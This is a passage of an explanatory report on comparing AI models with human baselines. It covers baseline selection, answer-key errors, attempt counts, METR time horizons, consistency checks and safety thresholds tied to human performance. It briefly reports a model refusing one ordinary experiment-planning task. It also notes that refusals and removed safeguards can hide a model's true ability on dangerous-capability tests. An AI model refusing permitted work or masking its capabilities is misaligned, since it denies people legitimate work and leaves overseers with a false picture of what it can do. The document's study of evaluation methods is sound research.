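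Skills built by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards usually need less elicitation, since training has already made the successful behaviour more likely. On a similar task, a user can sample several attempts and check them the same way. Supervision becomes difficult when the model applies the skill to something the check does not cover, such as choosing which theorem to prove or designing a large program. Supervisors can divide the work and check the parts that have a test, but a judge still has to assess the choice of parts and whether the combined result is what someone wanted.

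## What comparisons with people can and cannot show

Supervisors who can't grade a model's work often compare its score on a test with people's scores. The result depends on the human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. A model can score higher than one group and lower than another on the same questions, so readers learn little from a claim that it exceeds people unless they know who those people were and under what conditions they took the test.

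### How researchers build a human baseline

The result of a comparison with people depends on which people take the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, because it aims to compare AI with the full range of human ability. That sample would be little use for judging whether a model can do specialist laboratory work, since most adults would score close to zero. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks relevant to biological weapons, required its human participants to have a doctorate in a field such as molecular biology, or equivalent industry experience, along with at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work and two years of Python programming.

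The biologists had up to five hours for each task and received $200 for each one they finished. They were not allowed to use AI, and the researchers checked this by reviewing screenshots and comparing submissions with models' answers. Paying by the task may reward speed over care, because someone who finishes in two hours earns $100 an hour and someone who uses all five earns $40.

Conditions were very different in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which recruited 424 online workers at £15 an hour. They spent about three minutes on each item and could use the internet and AI tools, provided they did not rely on AI alone. Their scores therefore partly measure the tools, which makes them a reasonable guide to how well people work today but not to what people can do unaided.

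The researchers must then combine the scores. Suppose three experts score 60%, 70% and 80%, and their majority vote scores 85%. A model that scores 75% does better than the average expert but worse than the best expert and the majority vote.

When the best expert is chosen after the test, that expert's score is also partly luck. If ten experts each have a 70% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, the top score will average about 80%. A model with a true accuracy of 75% would look worse than the best expert even though it is better than all ten. Researchers can avoid this by picking the best expert on half of the questions and using only that expert's score on the other half.

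### The same system against different people

*Superhuman* can mean better than the average person, the average expert, any individual or all of humanity together, as *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out. A medical study from October 2026 shows why the choice matters. Microsoft tested MAI-DxO, a system of several AI "doctors" that propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians.

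Those physicians could use textbooks and search the web. Physicians without reference materials scored 22%, according to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). The system was 3.8 times as accurate as the physicians without references and 2.3 times as accurate as those with them. An earlier announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), reported a score of up to 85% for the system, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The system's score hardly changed between the two announcements, so most of the drop from more than four times to 2.3 came from a stronger human baseline.

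The baseline could be stronger still. 박 reports an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the physicians were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals give cases this difficult to specialists or teams. A team would also be a closer match for a system built as a panel. The 36% is a group figure, so it does not show how close the best physician came. On emergency-department cases, where generalists are a more suitable comparison, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

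The study is good evidence that MAI-DxO beats generalists at solving written cases. It doesn't show that the system beats a hospital's usual way of handling such cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that a simulation cannot establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

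Atari games are an older example of a weak baseline. Researchers used to report scores on a scale where random play counts as 0% and a human tester as 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the human world records on this scale and found a median of 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading program at the time, had a median of 200%, above the tester's score but far below the records.

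Researchers also have to choose what to measure. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models plan machine-learning experiments. They hired 24 experienced researchers, at least two for each of eight tasks, and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. A separate AI agent wrote all the code for both people and models, so that only the planning differed. They compared the best human attempt on each task with each model's average over six runs.

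Claude Opus 5.5 still beat the experts, who needed 2.3 times as much computing to reach comparable scores, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. By this measure, the leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn instead compared final scores, regardless of how much computing each run had used, the doubling time was 14.6 months and there was no sign of acceleration. Together, these results suggest that models find good solutions much sooner than they used to, but that their final solutions are improving more slowly.

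A test designed for people may measure something different in a model. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* discusses GPT-4's high marks on the American bar exam. The exam is useful because people who pass it usually have other skills that lawyers need, but nobody had shown that the same skills go together in a language model.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Many tests take human labels as the correct answers. If 5% of them are wrong, a model that is always right scores 95%, while one that copies the annotators perfectly scores 100%. More generally, let e be the share of wrong labels, a the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled questions, and m the chance that it repeats a wrong label. Its score is then

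(1 − e)a + em

Suppose e is 5%. One model is right 97% of the time on every kind of question and almost never repeats the annotators' mistakes, so it scores about 92%. A second model is right on 94% of the correctly labelled questions and repeats 90% of the wrong labels, so it scores about 94%, although its true accuracy is at most 90%. Likelihood training on labels from the same annotators would tend to produce the second kind of model.

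A stalled score can be a sign of this problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, cites several biology benchmarks on which scores levelled off well below 100%, probably in part because of errors in the questions or answers. It asks developers to state who wrote the answer key and how it was checked. For answers that people grade, it also asks who the graders were, how much they agreed and whether they knew which answers came from a model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences.

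One common safeguard is to have independent experts answer each question and drop the questions on which they disagree. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it removes many of the questions on which a model could have shown that it knows more than the experts. It also leaves in every mistake the experts share.

Researchers can sometimes show that a model is more accurate than its annotators without knowing the right answers. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) offers a method that compares both with a perfect judge whom nobody can consult. A simplified argument of this kind starts from how often annotators agree. Suppose each annotator is right with probability p, and one being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. Then any two annotators are both right, and so agree, at least p² of the time. If they agree on 81% of questions, p can't be above 90%. Now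 suppose a model gives the annotators' majority answer on 95% of questions, and this shared answer is wrong on at most 3% of all questions. The model must then be right on at least 92% of questions, which is more than the typical annotator.

The 3% is the weak point, because a model that learned from the annotators may share many of their mistakes. The 2021 paper concluded that, under its assumptions, several language models of the time were very probably superhuman on the tasks it examined. But *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that flaws in the tests favoured the models or made the comparison unfair. It concluded that there was no real evidence either that models understood language better than people or that people were still ahead. Language models have improved enormously since then, but a high score on a flawed test is still poor evidence.

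### One attempt at the default setting

A flawed answer key usually understates the ability of a model that is better than the annotators, and so does testing the model only once with an ordinary prompt. A model that usually fails on its first attempt may well succeed within ten, which matters whenever the user can tell which attempt worked. A biologist with five hours for a task can also try several approaches and submit the best. It is therefore unfair to compare the biologist's final answer with the model's first, or to give the model a hundred attempts and an answer key to choose between them.

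Cost is one way to decide how many attempts are fair. In the experiment-planning test, Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the human experts, and Jaffe and Sherburn suggest it could do substantially better on the experts' budget. Further training can also bring out abilities that prompting does not, so a low score for a model as released is weak evidence of what someone could achieve by fine-tuning it.

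Safety training complicates comparisons with people because a scorer may count a refusal as a failure. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight planning tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated that result as missing. *ABC-Bench* corrects its scores for refusals and marks a result as unreliable if the model refused at least half of the attempts. Testers can remove the safeguards first, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that models without them sometimes score lower, perhaps because the extra training needed to stop refusals does some damage.

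The information missing from a single score also depends on how the model gained its ability. The table lists how four of the effects described earlier change a comparison with people, and a fairer test for each.

| Effect | What it does to the comparison | A fairer test |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The model can beat individuals by avoiding their scattered mistakes while keeping the popular ones | Compare it with a panel's pooled answer and include questions that most people get wrong |
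| Selection | The model can beat every specialist on a mixed test without beating any of them in their own field | Compare it with the relevant specialists, one field at a time |
| Mode collapse | One answer looks as good as a person's, but a hundred answers contain far fewer ideas than a hundred people would have | Compare sets of answers, each from a different person or a new sample |
| Reinforcement learning | First attempts improve most on work like the checkable tasks in training | Report one attempt and many, and include work that no program can check |

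### When the tasks run out

A test stops distinguishing between models once they all solve nearly everything in it. To avoid this, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so that it can add harder tasks to the same scale. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time.

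METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

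1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Solving this for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, which METR (2026) writes as

h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a success rate of 80%, the bracket is 1/4. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of three hours if β is 1, but only 45 minutes if β is 0.5. So two models with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly in how reliable they are on shorter tasks.

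The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also times people who are new to each task. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new contractor.

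METR's time horizons are measured in human time, so errors in the human times carry over to the horizons. METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is much more reliable, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because multiplying all the human times by the same number doesn't change the ratio between two models' horizons. The doubling time could change if METR had timed more skilled people on the longer tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

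However, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes people does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting from two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A sudden jump on METR's chart can therefore come partly from the choice of scale.

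The shortage of long tasks was the more urgent problem in 2026. METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the model had solved so many of the tasks that its limit was hard to locate, and that the human times for many of the longest tasks were guesses. By May, METR was warning that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one specialist.

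METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially. The new tasks are difficult to place on a scale of human hours because timing people on longer tasks costs more and success on open-ended tasks is often hard to define.

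Models were weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. That result is only as reliable as the staff's judgement, which is probably good enough to identify useless designs but may not be good enough to recognise a test better than any they could have designed.

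### Evidence that needs no human answer

A proof checker can verify a model's result without an answer key, but it does not compare the model with people. The evidence that a model has surpassed people comes from the historical record, which is very strong when mathematicians had worked on a conjecture for 160 years but weak when nobody had tried to prove the theorem.

Even when no one can check whether a model's answer is right, contradictions between its answers can reveal errors. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested models against rules that a person can understand without knowing the right answer. A strong chess engine gave opposite assessments of boards that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would get better and then worse, which a record cannot do. An AI judge granted bail to a defendant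 only after the researchers had added a felony to the criminal record. In each case at least one of the model's answers must be wrong, and a person can see this without being an expert in chess, sport or law.

Passing such checks is much weaker evidence, because a model can be consistently wrong. Failing them doesn't show that a model is worse than people, since people contradict themselves too, and an engine that misjudges a few mirrored boards can still beat every human player. The checks are most useful for finding particular mistakes. They become less informative if developers train on the same rules, because a model can learn to make its answers agree without making them more accurate. Internal coherence maximization carries some of this risk.

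Predictions about future events can be scored without any expert's opinion, and they allow a fair comparison because neither the people nor the model can know the outcome. The result still depends on which people are chosen. *SciPredict*, which asked about the results of experiments, used a group in which 74% held doctorates and matched the questions to each person's expertise. It then had them answer again with the same background notes that the models received. This second round makes it easier to tell whether a model is ahead because it reasons better or because it has read more.

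The drawback is that this comparison needs many predictions. If experts are right 60% of the time and a model 70%, and each answers a separate set of questions, it takes 180 questions each for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Using the same questions for both can reduce the number. If the questions are about experiments that take a year, the model might be out of date before the results are in.

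Comparing models with each other is quicker, and the comparison can still involve people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster. The pilot randomly assigned each of them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because assignment was random, the more skilled people did not systematically get the better model, and the design still works when the models are better than the people. But the pilot measures only one task, and a ratio between two models cannot show how either compares with an unaided person.

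Researchers can link such ratios in a chain. If people are half as efficient as model A, and B is three times as efficient as A, then B is six times as efficient as people. Jaffe and Sherburn do something similar, using two older models and the human experts as reference points to place very weak and very strong models on one scale. An error in one ratio carries over to every later comparison that depends on it, and researchers must assume that comparing people with B directly would give the same result.

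### Safety thresholds based on human performance

Developers' safety frameworks name levels of ability at which the company promises stronger precautions, and some of these levels refer to what people can do. A current example is the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions a model must meet. Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution, as opposed to more computing power, must be a plausible cause. The baseline is in effect the pace that human researchers managed mostly by themselves.

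In November 2026 Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR had access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

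The interval around METR's estimate runs from about 1.3 to 3, which includes values well below and well above the threshold. The choice of baseline period could also determine whether the estimate crosses the threshold. If AI was already speeding up research by 20% in 2024 and 2025, a measured ratio of 1.8 would be about 2.2 relative to the pace of people alone. If progress had once been 25% faster than in METR's baseline period, without much help from AI, a measured ratio of 2 would fall to 1.6 relative to that earlier pace. Nobody can rerun those years with only human researchers to check. Outsiders have even less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

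A threshold for a specific skill, such as matching an expert at a dangerous laboratory task, avoids the historical problem but has all the others. Suppose the average expert succeeds 40% of the time and the best 70%, while a model succeeds 35% of the time on its first attempt and 65% within ten attempts. Whether the model has reached "expert level" depends on which experts and how many attempts the threshold specifies, and a framework could easily leave these details out. Developers should therefore decide which people to compare the model with, what tools and time those people get, and how many attempts to allow before they see the model's results, while nobody knows which choice would be convenient.

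Developers should also act before the central estimate reaches the threshold. Default prompts, refusals and faulty answer keys can all make a model look less able than it is, and for a dangerous ability, an unnecessary precaution usually does less harm than a missing one. If the interval runs from 1.3 to 3 and the threshold is 2, a cautious developer would act as though the model had crossed it.

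The average expert may also be the wrong person to compare with. If the danger is that a model could help an amateur, the relevant measure is how much better amateurs do with the model than without it. A model could help them a lot and still be worse than an expert. A trial that randomly assigns amateurs to work with or without the model would measure the improvement directly.

Once a model beats everyone who takes a test, a threshold set at human level gives no further warning, however much the model improves. Anthropic's threshold is better in this respect because it is based on a rate of progress, which can keep rising after AI overtakes individual researchers. For other abilities, developers will need thresholds based on what a system can do, such as carrying out a specified cyberattack from start to finish in a controlled test.
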